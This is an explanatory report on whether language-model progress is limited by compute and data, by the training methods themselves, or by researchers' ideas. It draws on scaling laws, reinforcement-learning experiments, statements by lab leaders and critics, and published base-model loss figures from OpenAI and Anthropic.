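# Whether language model progress is limited by technology or by research judgment and imagination

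## What does it mean for language models to reach a limit?

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Language models run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as well as AI agents that write software or search the web. They have improved a great deal since about 2020, in large part because developers trained bigger models on more text with more computing power. Researchers disagree about how long this can continue. Some think that current methods are close to their limit, others expect text, chips or money to run out, and others think that the field has tried too few ideas. People easily confuse these claims because each, if true, would show up on a chart as a line that stops rising. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how developers train language models and measure improvement.

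### How developers make a language model

To train a language model, developers first gather trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) from web pages, books, computer code and other sources, and remove duplicates and low-quality pages. The model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, which start out random. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model assigns a probability, at each point in the text, to every token that could come next. The training software then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that does come next. Nobody needs to label the text, because the next token serves as the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, puts pretraining at weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pretraining produces a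 base model, which can continue a passage of text but is generally not yet much use for practical work.

Developers judge a base model by its log-perplexity, or loss, on text that it has not seen. For each token of this test text, they take the probability that the model gave to the correct token and compute the negative logarithm. If the model was certain of the correct token, the error is 0. If it gave that token a probability of one half, the error is 0.69, and at one tenth it is 2.30. The loss is the average over all n tokens:

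loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln P(token i, given the tokens before it)

A lower loss is better. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is easier to picture. A model with a perplexity of 7 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Loss and perplexity both depend on how the developer splits text into tokens, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*. Losses from two companies are therefore not comparable unless both convert them to a common unit, such as bits per byte of text.

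Post-training covers everything done to the base model after pretraining. Developers usually begin by training it on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and a scoring procedure rewards the good ones. The scores may reflect human preferences, or in mathematics and programming they can come from an automatic check that the answer is right or that the code runs. In one common version, the model writes several answers to the same problem, a program checks each one, and training makes the better answers more likely. Reinforcement learning at first used little compute (arithmetic operations) compared with pretraining. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, calculate that it took 3.75% as much compute as pretraining for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early Chinese reasoning model.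 The amount has since grown quickly, and OpenAI used more than ten times as much for its o3 model as for the earlier o1.

A model can also use extra compute when answering a question, by first writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that replied at once answered with a sugar cube. A model that reasoned first checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the riddle, and correctly chose the coffee bean. According to the report, improvements in ability during 2025 came increasingly from post-training and this kind of reasoning, whereas earlier ones had come largely from bigger pretraining runs.

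No single chart shows whether language models are still improving. According to Mint's *Explained*, a newspaper account of his proposal, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki favours loss as the main measure, but concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically increases ability without reducing perplexity at all. Loss could therefore stay flat for a year while models learned to do far more. Test scores can also flatten while models keep improving, because the models already answer nearly every question correctly. A plateau, meaning a period in which some measure is flat or nearly flat, therefore describes only that measure and does not show why it flattened.

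### Why a slowing curve is normal

Before developers pay for a large pretraining run, they want to know what loss it will reach. They train many smaller models, record the loss of each, and fit a formula to the results which they can extend to larger sizes. Such a formula is a scaling law. The best-known example comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters:

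L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from their results. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, even a perfect reader cannot know how a stranger will finish a sentence. A/N^a is the additional loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the additional loss from the limited amount of training text. The exponents a and b determine how quickly these losses shrink as N and D grow. Developers can reduce these two losses but not E, so the sum of A/N^a and B/D^b is the reducible part of the loss.

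The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusions by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, or 6 × N × D in total, which is about 5.9 × 10^23 for Chinchilla. A model with ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens therefore needs 100 times the compute.

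| Parameters | Tokens | Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Loss due to limited size | Loss due to limited text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

A hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss only from about 1.94 to 1.81, but this halves the reducible part, from 0.247 to 0.124. Another hundredfold increase halves the reducible part again and lowers the total by only 0.06. Perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty, falls from 6.9 to 6.1 and then to 5.8. An ideal predictor would still have a perplexity of 5.4.

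These constants serve only as an illustration, because the fit behind them was faulty. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a chart in the 2022 paper and refitted the constants. They found that the original fitting software had stopped too early, and that rounding the exponent b from 0.2849 to 0.28 had added an error of about 13% to the term for limited text. The corrected value of E is 1.82. With the corrected constants, the same tenfold growth in parameters and tokens lowers the loss from 1.97 to 1.89 and removes a little over half of the reducible part, so the general pattern holds. However, the corrected fit leaves less room for improvement. It puts Chinchilla 0.16 above the floor, more than a third less than the original estimate of 0.25, although both fits use essentially the same experiments.

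Diminishing returns are therefore part of the law itself. Even when models follow the formula exactly, each hundredfold increase in compute reduces loss by less than the one before. For this reason, researchers usually subtract the floor, E, and plot the remaining loss against compute on logarithmic axes. On such a chart a power law is approximately a straight line, as the textbook treatment in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows, and a real break in the trend would appear as a bend. However, subtracting the wrong value of E also bends a straight line, or can straighten a bent one, and nobody knows the true value for the mixture of text used to train a modern model. Mint reports that Pachocki, too, lists the unknown floor among the weaknesses of his yardstick. He expects apparent progress to slow as models approach the floor, and each small gain to bring a larger leap in intelligence.

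Whether small gains are worth having depends on how loss relates to what a model can do. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models trained on the same mixture of text have similar abilities when they reach the same loss, even if they differ in size, length of training or internal design. However, the relationship between loss and ability varies widely from task to task, and ability does not always rise steadily as loss falls. A drop in loss from 1.81 to 1.75 might greatly improve performance on one task and leave it unchanged on another. This evidence makes Pachocki's expectation of larger leaps near the floor plausible, but a scaling law cannot establish it.

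Sceptics argue from the same arithmetic that scaling cannot last. *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026) uses a simpler formula, with no floor on the loss, and exponents that typically lie between 0.05 and 0.10. At an exponent of 0.10, halving the loss takes 2^10, or 1,024, times the resources. At 0.05 it takes about a million times. These requirements are a fair reason for concern, but under this formula the loss keeps falling as long as resources grow. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) draws what seems the more useful conclusion, that scaling can continue despite diminishing returns if hardware, software and training methods repeatedly double in efficiency. In its worked example, a developer on a fixed budget would need between six and seven such doublings to halve the reducible loss.

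### Three kinds of limit

A resource limit comes from the supply of data, chips, power or money. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an evaluation across 83 languages in which models did substantially worse on those with limited digital resources. A developer who wants a better model for such a language can buy more chips, but there may be no more text to buy. Making the model bigger helps only up to a point. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) points out that in the 2022 formula, loss keeps falling as a model grows, even on a fixed body of text, whereas real models eventually start to memorise their training data and do worse on new data. In its toy experiment with 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the best model size was around 250,000 parameters. For any fixed amount of data, the lowest achievable loss is above E, and even unlimited compute does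 not reduce it.

A method limit is a level of ability that a given method cannot pass however much a developer scales it. For example, a program that predicts each word from only the word before it will tend to continue "The keys to the old cabinet" with "is", although the sentence needs "are", because it uses only "cabinet". More text would improve its estimate of which words follow "cabinet" but would never supply the information that the subject is "keys". Even with endless text and compute, the program's prediction error would stay well above the minimum set by the unpredictability of the language. Scaling laws do not rule out a similar minimum error for today's models. According to Bryant and Liu, the constants in a fitted law hold only for one type of network, one source of training data and one training procedure, so the law describes how far that particular method will go but not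 how far alternatives would.

A research limit exists because a better idea was within reach but nobody proposed, tested or funded it. Reinforcement learning provides a small and well-measured example. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time comparing training procedures, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters that was learning to solve mathematics problems. They measured the share of correct answers on 1,000 problems held back from training, with 16 attempts at each, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the results. In simplified notation:

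R = R0 + (Rmax − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^k)

R is the share of correct answers after an amount of compute C, and R0 is the share at the start. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and k sets how steeply R rises. As C grows, R approaches the ceiling Rmax but stays below it. Different procedures had different ceilings, one of which was 0.52.

Part of that ceiling came from a mismatch between two pieces of software. Reinforcement learning at this scale uses one program to generate answers and another to update the model, and the two computed slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. The update rule depends on the ratio between these probabilities, so even small discrepancies harmed training. Researchers at the Chinese company MiniMax had traced the problem mainly to the last layer of the network and corrected it by using 32-bit numbers there. When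 Khatri and colleagues applied the correction, the estimated ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61, with the same model and the same training problems. Anybody who had seen only the lower curve could have mistaken it for a limit of the method. Programmers had used 32-bit numbers for decades, but researchers had to realize that they mattered in that layer. However, the ceilings are extrapolated from a type of curve that always levels off, although longer runs of the stable procedures did follow the predicted path. Also, most of the other changes the team tried, including several reputed to raise peak performance, mainly affected the speed of learning and left the ceiling roughly where it was.

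In one larger case, developers followed a mistaken balance between model size and training data until Hoffmann and colleagues corrected it in 2022.

### A test, and why it is hard to apply

Language models have reached a research limit if, with resources held fixed, an idea that people could have had at the time would have lifted the limit. This is true whatever the shape of the progress curve. If no such idea would have lifted it but more data, chips, power or money would have, the limit was one of resources. If neither would have helped, the field had reached the limit of its method and had, for the time being, no way around it. Without the condition that people could have had the idea at the time, every limit would count as a research limit, since some future discovery might always have removed it.

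Historians of the field can study what researchers published and sometimes what they tried and abandoned, but not experiments that nobody thought of or that nobody had the means to run. A later success with old ingredients is good evidence of a research limit, as with the 32-bit correction, but a long period without success proves very little, because it could mean either that no better idea existed or that nobody had looked in the right place. Pachocki believes that such oversights are common. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he wrote that simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years. His remark is based on ideas that somebody eventually noticed, so it does not show how many remain unnoticed.

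It is also hard to say when an idea became feasible. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki recalls that GPT-4 was already proficient at using chains of thought, which motivated the company to develop the ability deliberately. Training a much weaker base model to reason at length might well have failed. If so, the idea became feasible only after somebody had paid for a model as good as GPT-4. Developers' failure to try it sooner may look in hindsight like a lack of imagination, but it would be partly explained by a shortage of compute.

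It is just as easy to mistake a shortage of chips for a research limit, because judging an idea also takes compute. Khatri and colleagues found that some procedures which looked better in small experiments fell behind when the team projected their results to large amounts of compute. A researcher with only a few chips could therefore reject the better procedure on sound evidence. The good idea would go unused, which fits the definition of a research limit even though the cause is a lack of chips. The team complains that this dependence on large experiments sidelines most academic researchers.

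One kind of limit can also turn into another. A shortage of text in a particular language is a resource limit until somebody finds a way to carry over more of what a model has learned from other languages. After that, how far the model gets depends on the quality of the method. Similarly, Bryant and Liu calculate that when new text becomes expensive, a developer should collect less of it and train on the same text more times, which makes progress depend less on data and more on compute. In reinforcement learning, a better training procedure raised the ceiling of 0.52, but Khatri and colleagues found that a larger model also reached a higher ceiling, so a developer with money and no new ideas could have got past it too.

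## Who thinks progress is limited, and by what?

Researchers and company leaders disagree about which of these limits progress will reach first, and some doubt that it will reach any of them soon. Many are asking about progress toward artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which usually means an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, while others ask only whether next year's models will be better than this year's. Most of the best-known participants have a stake in the answer. Anthropic and OpenAI sell products built on current methods, and several prominent doubters have founded companies to replace those methods.

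| Who | What holds progress back | What current methods will achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | Mainly the amount of compute and data | Very probably a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years |
| Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI | Increasingly, confidence that the systems are safe | AI that helps to build its own successors |
| Bob McGrew, former head of research at OpenAI | The obvious improvements to reasoning will run out | AGI, without further breakthroughs |
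| Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of Safe Superintelligence | Too few ideas | Continued improvement, with something important missing |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic | The design of the models | No general intelligence from scaling alone |
| The AI100 panel, based at Stanford University | Scarce new data and costly compute | Less from scale, more from reasoning and better algorithms |

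### More of the same

In February 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, that he still held a hypothesis he had written down in 2017 called the "Big Blob of Compute". According to this hypothesis, clever new techniques matter little, and progress depends on about seven things. Five are the amount of compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, and an objective that developers can keep scaling up. The other two concern numerical stability, meaning that the arithmetic inside the network stays reliable during training. These two leave some room for ideas. The 32-bit correction to reinforcement learning fixed a problem of this kind, so Amodei could accept that it mattered without giving up his hypothesis.

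Amodei's evidence is that pretraining still brings gains at Anthropic and that reinforcement learning now behaves the same way. On mathematics contests and many other tasks, each tenfold increase in training time adds about the same number of points to a model's score. He also compares reinforcement learning today with the early days of pretraining. GPT-1, a language model that OpenAI trained on a narrow body of fiction, did poorly on other kinds of text, and models began to generalize only when developers trained them on a broad sample of the web. Amodei expects models to generalize in the same way as reinforcement learning spreads from contest problems to many kinds of work.

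A straight line like this does not show how far the gains will go. The S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted to their reinforcement learning runs is also nearly straight in the middle before it levels off, so a developer at that stage would see the pattern Amodei describes whether the ceiling was near or far.

Amodei, the best-known defender of scaling, uses the phrase "end of the exponential" to mean that models are close to the goal, not that progress will stall. He puts the chance of reaching the goal within ten years at 90%. He attributes about half of the remaining 10% to outside shocks, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys chip factories. The other half is the chance that scaling has a limit on tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

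Pachocki also expects rapid progress, but for partly different reasons. In a September 2026 post, he wrote that OpenAI strongly expects the current pace to lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly help improve their successors, according to Kumari's *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (2026). In an essay two months later, he published the losses of OpenAI's base models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and suggested that deep learning research might speed up like an avalanche around 2027. Huxiu's Chinese account of the essay, *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), reports that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed unaided doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October.

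Amodei plays down the need for new ideas, whereas Pachocki believes that simple ones often go unnoticed and expects AI to do more of the searching for them. If Pachocki is right, developers could use compute to find ideas, and a lack of ideas would limit progress less even if human researchers became no more imaginative. Patel now holds a similar view. Early in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected it by 2030 because he thought AI would soon match the best human AI researchers.

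In The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*, Pachocki also says he hopes and expects voluntary slowdowns by developers to become common until the industry has shared safety standards. Such slowdowns could make measured progress level off before developers reach a limit in resources, methods or research.

### A ceiling, or a missing idea

Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks nobody will reach human-level AI just by scaling language models, and that his new company is instead building systems that learn how the world works from sights and sounds as well as words. Gary Marcus has argued since at least 2022 that general intelligence will require new designs for the network itself, and does so again in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs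 beyond mere scaling*. Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, and attributes much of the doubt to a hunch that such a crude strategy could not create superintelligence.

Sutskever is also convinced that something is missing, but his argument is mostly about why so few people are finding it. He was a co-founder and chief scientist of OpenAI, and his present company has raised $3 billion to do research without rushing to release products. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that the years from 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research, when people tried one idea after another to see whether anything interesting happened. Then scaling laws and GPT-3 convinced everybody that models would improve if they put more compute and data into larger networks. An age of scaling followed, which he dates roughly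 from 2020 to 2025. Companies liked this recipe because it carried little risk, and they all began to do the same thing, which he said led to a world with "more companies than ideas".

Sutskever thinks that this age is ending because pretraining text is finite and scale is already so large. He accepts that models at 100 times the present scale would be different, but he does not believe the increase would transform everything. Scaling laws cannot show whether he is right, because they predict loss rather than ability. Pachocki expects far more than Sutskever does from further small reductions in loss.

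Developers have meanwhile turned to scaling reinforcement learning, which Sutskever hesitates to call scaling. A long attempt at a problem uses a lot of compute and teaches the model relatively little, so he asks whether developers could use that compute more productively. One of his examples is a value function, a learned estimate of how well an attempt is going. With a good value function, a model that gives up on a line of reasoning after a thousand steps could learn from that mistake before its final answer is graded. He expects this to speed up learning, but he thinks developers could achieve the same results without a value function, only more slowly. He sees a more fundamental problem in how models generalize, which they do far worse than people.

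Sutskever argues from history that ideas are now scarcer than compute. In the 1990s, he says, researchers had good ideas, but their computers were too small to demonstrate them convincingly. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the deep learning boom, needed only two graphics chips. The experiments behind the transformer, the 2017 network design that today's language models are based on, used no more than 64, which he reckons equal to about two modern ones. If such important ideas took so little compute to demonstrate, large companies have more than enough compute to test the next one.

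Patel objected that researchers widely adopted the transformer only after it had worked at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. A small experiment can therefore be enough to try an idea but not to recognize its importance. Sutskever's examples are also all successes. An idea that works only at large scale would have failed on two chips, so it would not be on his list. His examples make it plausible that some important ideas can still be found with little compute, but they do not show that most can.

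In the same interview he predicted that current approaches would "go some distance and then peter out", and that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. Three days later he clarified on X that scaling would keep bringing improvements and progress would not stall, but something important would still be missing. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) describes this as walking back his comments. That is only partly fair, because although "peter out" is hard to reconcile with progress that does not stall, he had already told Patel that models would keep improving without becoming what he was looking for. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a critical commentary, also found the message of his clarification in the original interview.

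A year later, his clarified prediction of continued improvement has held up well. In November 2026 mathematicians at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Huxiu reports that the computer-checked proof is about 17 million lines long. It is harder to test whether something important is still missing, because Sutskever declines to describe his ideas about it in detail. The *Highlights* commentary suggests that his secrecy may hide that he has no ideas his rivals lack. Neither his silence nor this suspicion is evidence about whether a better method exists.

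### Shortages of data and compute

The AI100 panel puts more weight on resources. AI100, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, asks a group of experts to assess the field every five years. The 2026 panel of 12, chaired by Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford, published its report on 10 November. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists as the panel's first conclusion that scaling drove the main advances in generative AI over the past five years but is now running into data and compute constraints. These constraints are shifting the frontier toward reasoning and compute used while a model answers.

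Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* that the study's panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason, because new high-quality data is running short and compute for the leading models costs too much. The headline goes further than the panel's conclusions. The panel also called the pace of the past five years unprecedented, and wrote that if it continued, the next five should surprise people just as much. The panel therefore describes a change of method more than an end to progress. However, longer reasoning also uses compute, so the change helps more with a shortage of text than with a shortage of chips.

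Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) explains why resources might have been unusually easy to find until now. Before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games. Vast amounts of text were already digital, and most office work had moved to computers. AI companies could draw on all of this at once. The world's supply of AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022, or roughly fivefold a year. Developers can redirect existing factories and collect existing text only once, after which growth has to come from new supply. Yet the same essay counts five companies that could spend billions of dollars on leading models and judges that three of them have not succeeded, so resources, however necessary they may be, have not been sufficient.

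The *Highlights* commentary points out that reinforcement learning may run into the same difficulty. It took such a small share of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training compute that a developer could do ten times as much and raise the total by only about a third. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, the same tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Further gains then require much more compute, even if reinforcement learning works as well as before. Sutskever told Patel that companies already spend more on reinforcement learning than on pretraining, but his source was posts on Twitter, so the timing is uncertain.

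Stanford HAI, the institute that hosts AI100, also publishes a yearly survey of the field. Its *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) states that AI capability "is not plateauing" and is accelerating. As evidence it cites SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair faults in real software, where performance rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year. This finding is compatible with the panel's warning, because the index measures what models can do, while the warning concerns the data and compute that go into them. Developers can make up for scarcer inputs with better methods, at least for a time.

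### Mixed views

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a 2026 talk that he would bet "there is another new architecture to find", with a gain as large as that of transformers over LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time. He added that he would look for such a breakthrough, with AI's help according to Marcus, who quotes the remark with several cuts. In his headline, Marcus says Altman conceded that AGI needs major breakthroughs beyond scaling. The quoted words don't establish this, because a person can bet that a much better architecture exists and still expect the present one to reach AGI. Marcus has better grounds for contrasting the remark with Altman's claim, 14 months earlier, that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. If the new architecture is already within reach, Altman's bet implies that the field is limited by research.

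Marcus also counts Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among those who are "no longer on board" with pure scaling. Marcus doesn't quote him, so it is unclear whether Hassabis doubts that scaling works or only that it will be enough by itself. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, thinks a stall is possible but unlikely.

McGrew is confident about AGI but expects progress to slow. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, he compares two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-preview and the later o3, which could use tools, such as other software, while reasoning. OpenAI's researchers already wanted this while training o1, but it was hard to build and took six months. McGrew expects the next steps to be much less obvious, and progress in reasoning to keep slowing as developers use up the easy improvements.

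### What a survey of researchers shows

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published the most widely cited survey on this question in its March 2025 panel report on the future of AI research. Of 475 respondents, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

This figure comes from a question about AGI, though people often cite it as evidence that researchers expect progress to stall. Somebody who holds Sutskever's clarified view would answer "unlikely" while expecting models to keep improving, and "likely" could come from somebody who agrees with McGrew and expects improvement to slow. To measure whether researchers expect a plateau, a survey would need a question about whether a specific measure, such as loss or the length of task that a model can complete, will flatten by a given date.

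The answers also depend on what respondents counted as a current approach. In early 2025, developers had only recently begun using large amounts of reinforcement learning to train models to reason, so some respondents may have been judging pretraining alone and others pretraining combined with reinforcement learning. Because they all answered before the advances of 2026, the survey is only weak evidence of what researchers believe now.

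## Did training better base models stall, and why did it speed up again?

The belief that language models had hit a wall spread in November 2024. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Orion, the model OpenAI intended as a successor to GPT-4, improved on earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported that an upcoming version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations and that Anthropic had delayed its largest new model, Claude 3.5 Opus. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, a newsletter article from the following month, noted that for about a year the leading companies had released small and mid-sized models that did surprisingly well, but no large ones that did dramatically better. Google had not replaced Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and Anthropic had removed from its website the promise that Claude 3.5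 Opus would arrive "later this year".

The same article gives a rival explanation from SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic had finished Claude 3.5 Opus and the model had performed as well as scaling predicted, but Anthropic kept it in-house and used it to generate training examples for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to help score that model's answers. This is plausible because a company has little reason to sell a large model if it can pass most of that model's ability on to a small one with a much lower price. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for the earlier Claude 3 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

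OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and many people found it disappointing. Lee (2025) wrote in *OpenAI just released GPT-5—it just didn’t call it that* that the model showed both the power and the limits of pretrained models. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of the research group Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at programming than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

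GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Earlier GPT models had each been roughly 100 times larger than the one before, and at that rate GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations of pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that it used less than GPT-4.5. This shows only that OpenAI chose not to attempt a larger run, though many readers took it as confirmation that scaling no longer worked. You estimates that a run of 10^27 operations would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them for experiments and for serving users. Researchers had meanwhile found ways to improve answers that needed less compute. Transformer concluded in October 2025 that pretraining had paused, and Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6 to resume the growth.

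### How steady improvement can look flat

People may see a plateau even if models improve at a constant rate, partly because tests run out of difficult questions. Pachocki writes in OpenAI's post that models had largely saturated the tests of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 era by the time of GPT-4, so progress would have seemed to stop in 2023 to anyone still using those tests.

A test that has become too easy can also make progress look faster than it is. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures how long a human programmer would need for the programming tasks a model can complete. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports estimates of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, twice the estimate for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, from two months earlier. However, Claude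 Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks remained that could show the limit of its ability. METR's confidence interval for it runs from 5 hours, slightly below the estimate for GPT-5.2, to 66 hours. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real.

Frequent releases also make progress harder to notice. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. A 14-point gain is easy to notice if a company delivers it in one yearly release. Spread over six releases, it comes to a little over 2 points each, which is less than the uncertainty in a single model's score (for o3, the 90% confidence interval is about 3 points wide). A user who compares each new model only with the last one might reasonably report each time that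 little had changed.

How much progress people notice also depends on what they use models for. Someone who only asks for help with tasks that would take a person five minutes would have seen a clear difference between GPT-3.5 and o1 but little between o1 and GPT-5, even though METR's time-horizon estimate more than quadrupled between those two.

The best models may also be unreleased. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes figures that Anthropic published in December 2026. The article, from a Chinese technology outlet, lists three internal models from August, September and November that the company had not released. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining of its next leading model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. A voluntary delay like this can by itself flatten a chart of model progress.

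### The loss of OpenAI's base models

Base-model loss avoids several of these problems. It can keep falling until models approach the lowest possible loss, and it does not depend on what users ask. The leading companies treated their loss figures as trade secrets until November 2026, when Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models to propose that developers agree on safety limits tied to this measure. OpenAI measured the losses on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it had kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

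Pachocki gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. 机器之心 gives the more exact figures for later models and the scores on Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index.

| Model | Date | Base-model loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
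| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | |

Perplexity on code fell from 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The corresponding losses are far below the loss of almost 2 that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives for Chinchilla, because code is much more predictable than ordinary prose.

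Loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, at the end of 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that OpenAI's progress over those almost three years came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Base models began to improve again with GPT-5.3 in early 2026. People who reported a pretraining slowdown were therefore right about the base models in OpenAI's products, and the illusions described above do not account for it.

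METR fitted two joined straight lines to the published losses, leaving out the unreleased model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is uncertain, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as 4 to 10.

The earlier figure of 0.022 averages two very different periods. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in at most 14 months, which is at least 0.07 a year. It then fell by less than 0.01 in the two years between GPT-4 and o3. The pace of 2026 is dozens of times faster than in that flat period, but at most a little over twice as fast as between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It could even be slower than that earlier step, depending on which version of GPT-3.5 OpenAI measured. Pretraining may therefore have returned to a speed it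 had reached before. A single earlier step is too little evidence to establish this, but it is a reason not to treat "seven times faster" as a change from a steady historical rate.

### Abilities grew while base models stood still

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same base-model loss, yet their scores on Anthropic's index rose from 127 to 142.5 and then 149. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a base-model loss of 0.279 in Anthropic's units, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. These gains must have come mainly after pretraining. This fits SemiAnalysis's account of a larger model that generated examples and helped score answers, although it does not show how good that larger model was.

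These figures also help explain why GPT-4.5 disappointed people. It was the best base model OpenAI had released and scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, but o1 was already on sale and scored higher still because OpenAI had trained it to reason. GPT-4.5 also beats Claude 3.6 Sonnet on Anthropic's index, even though Claude 3.6 Sonnet was better at programming. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* points out that a safety limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

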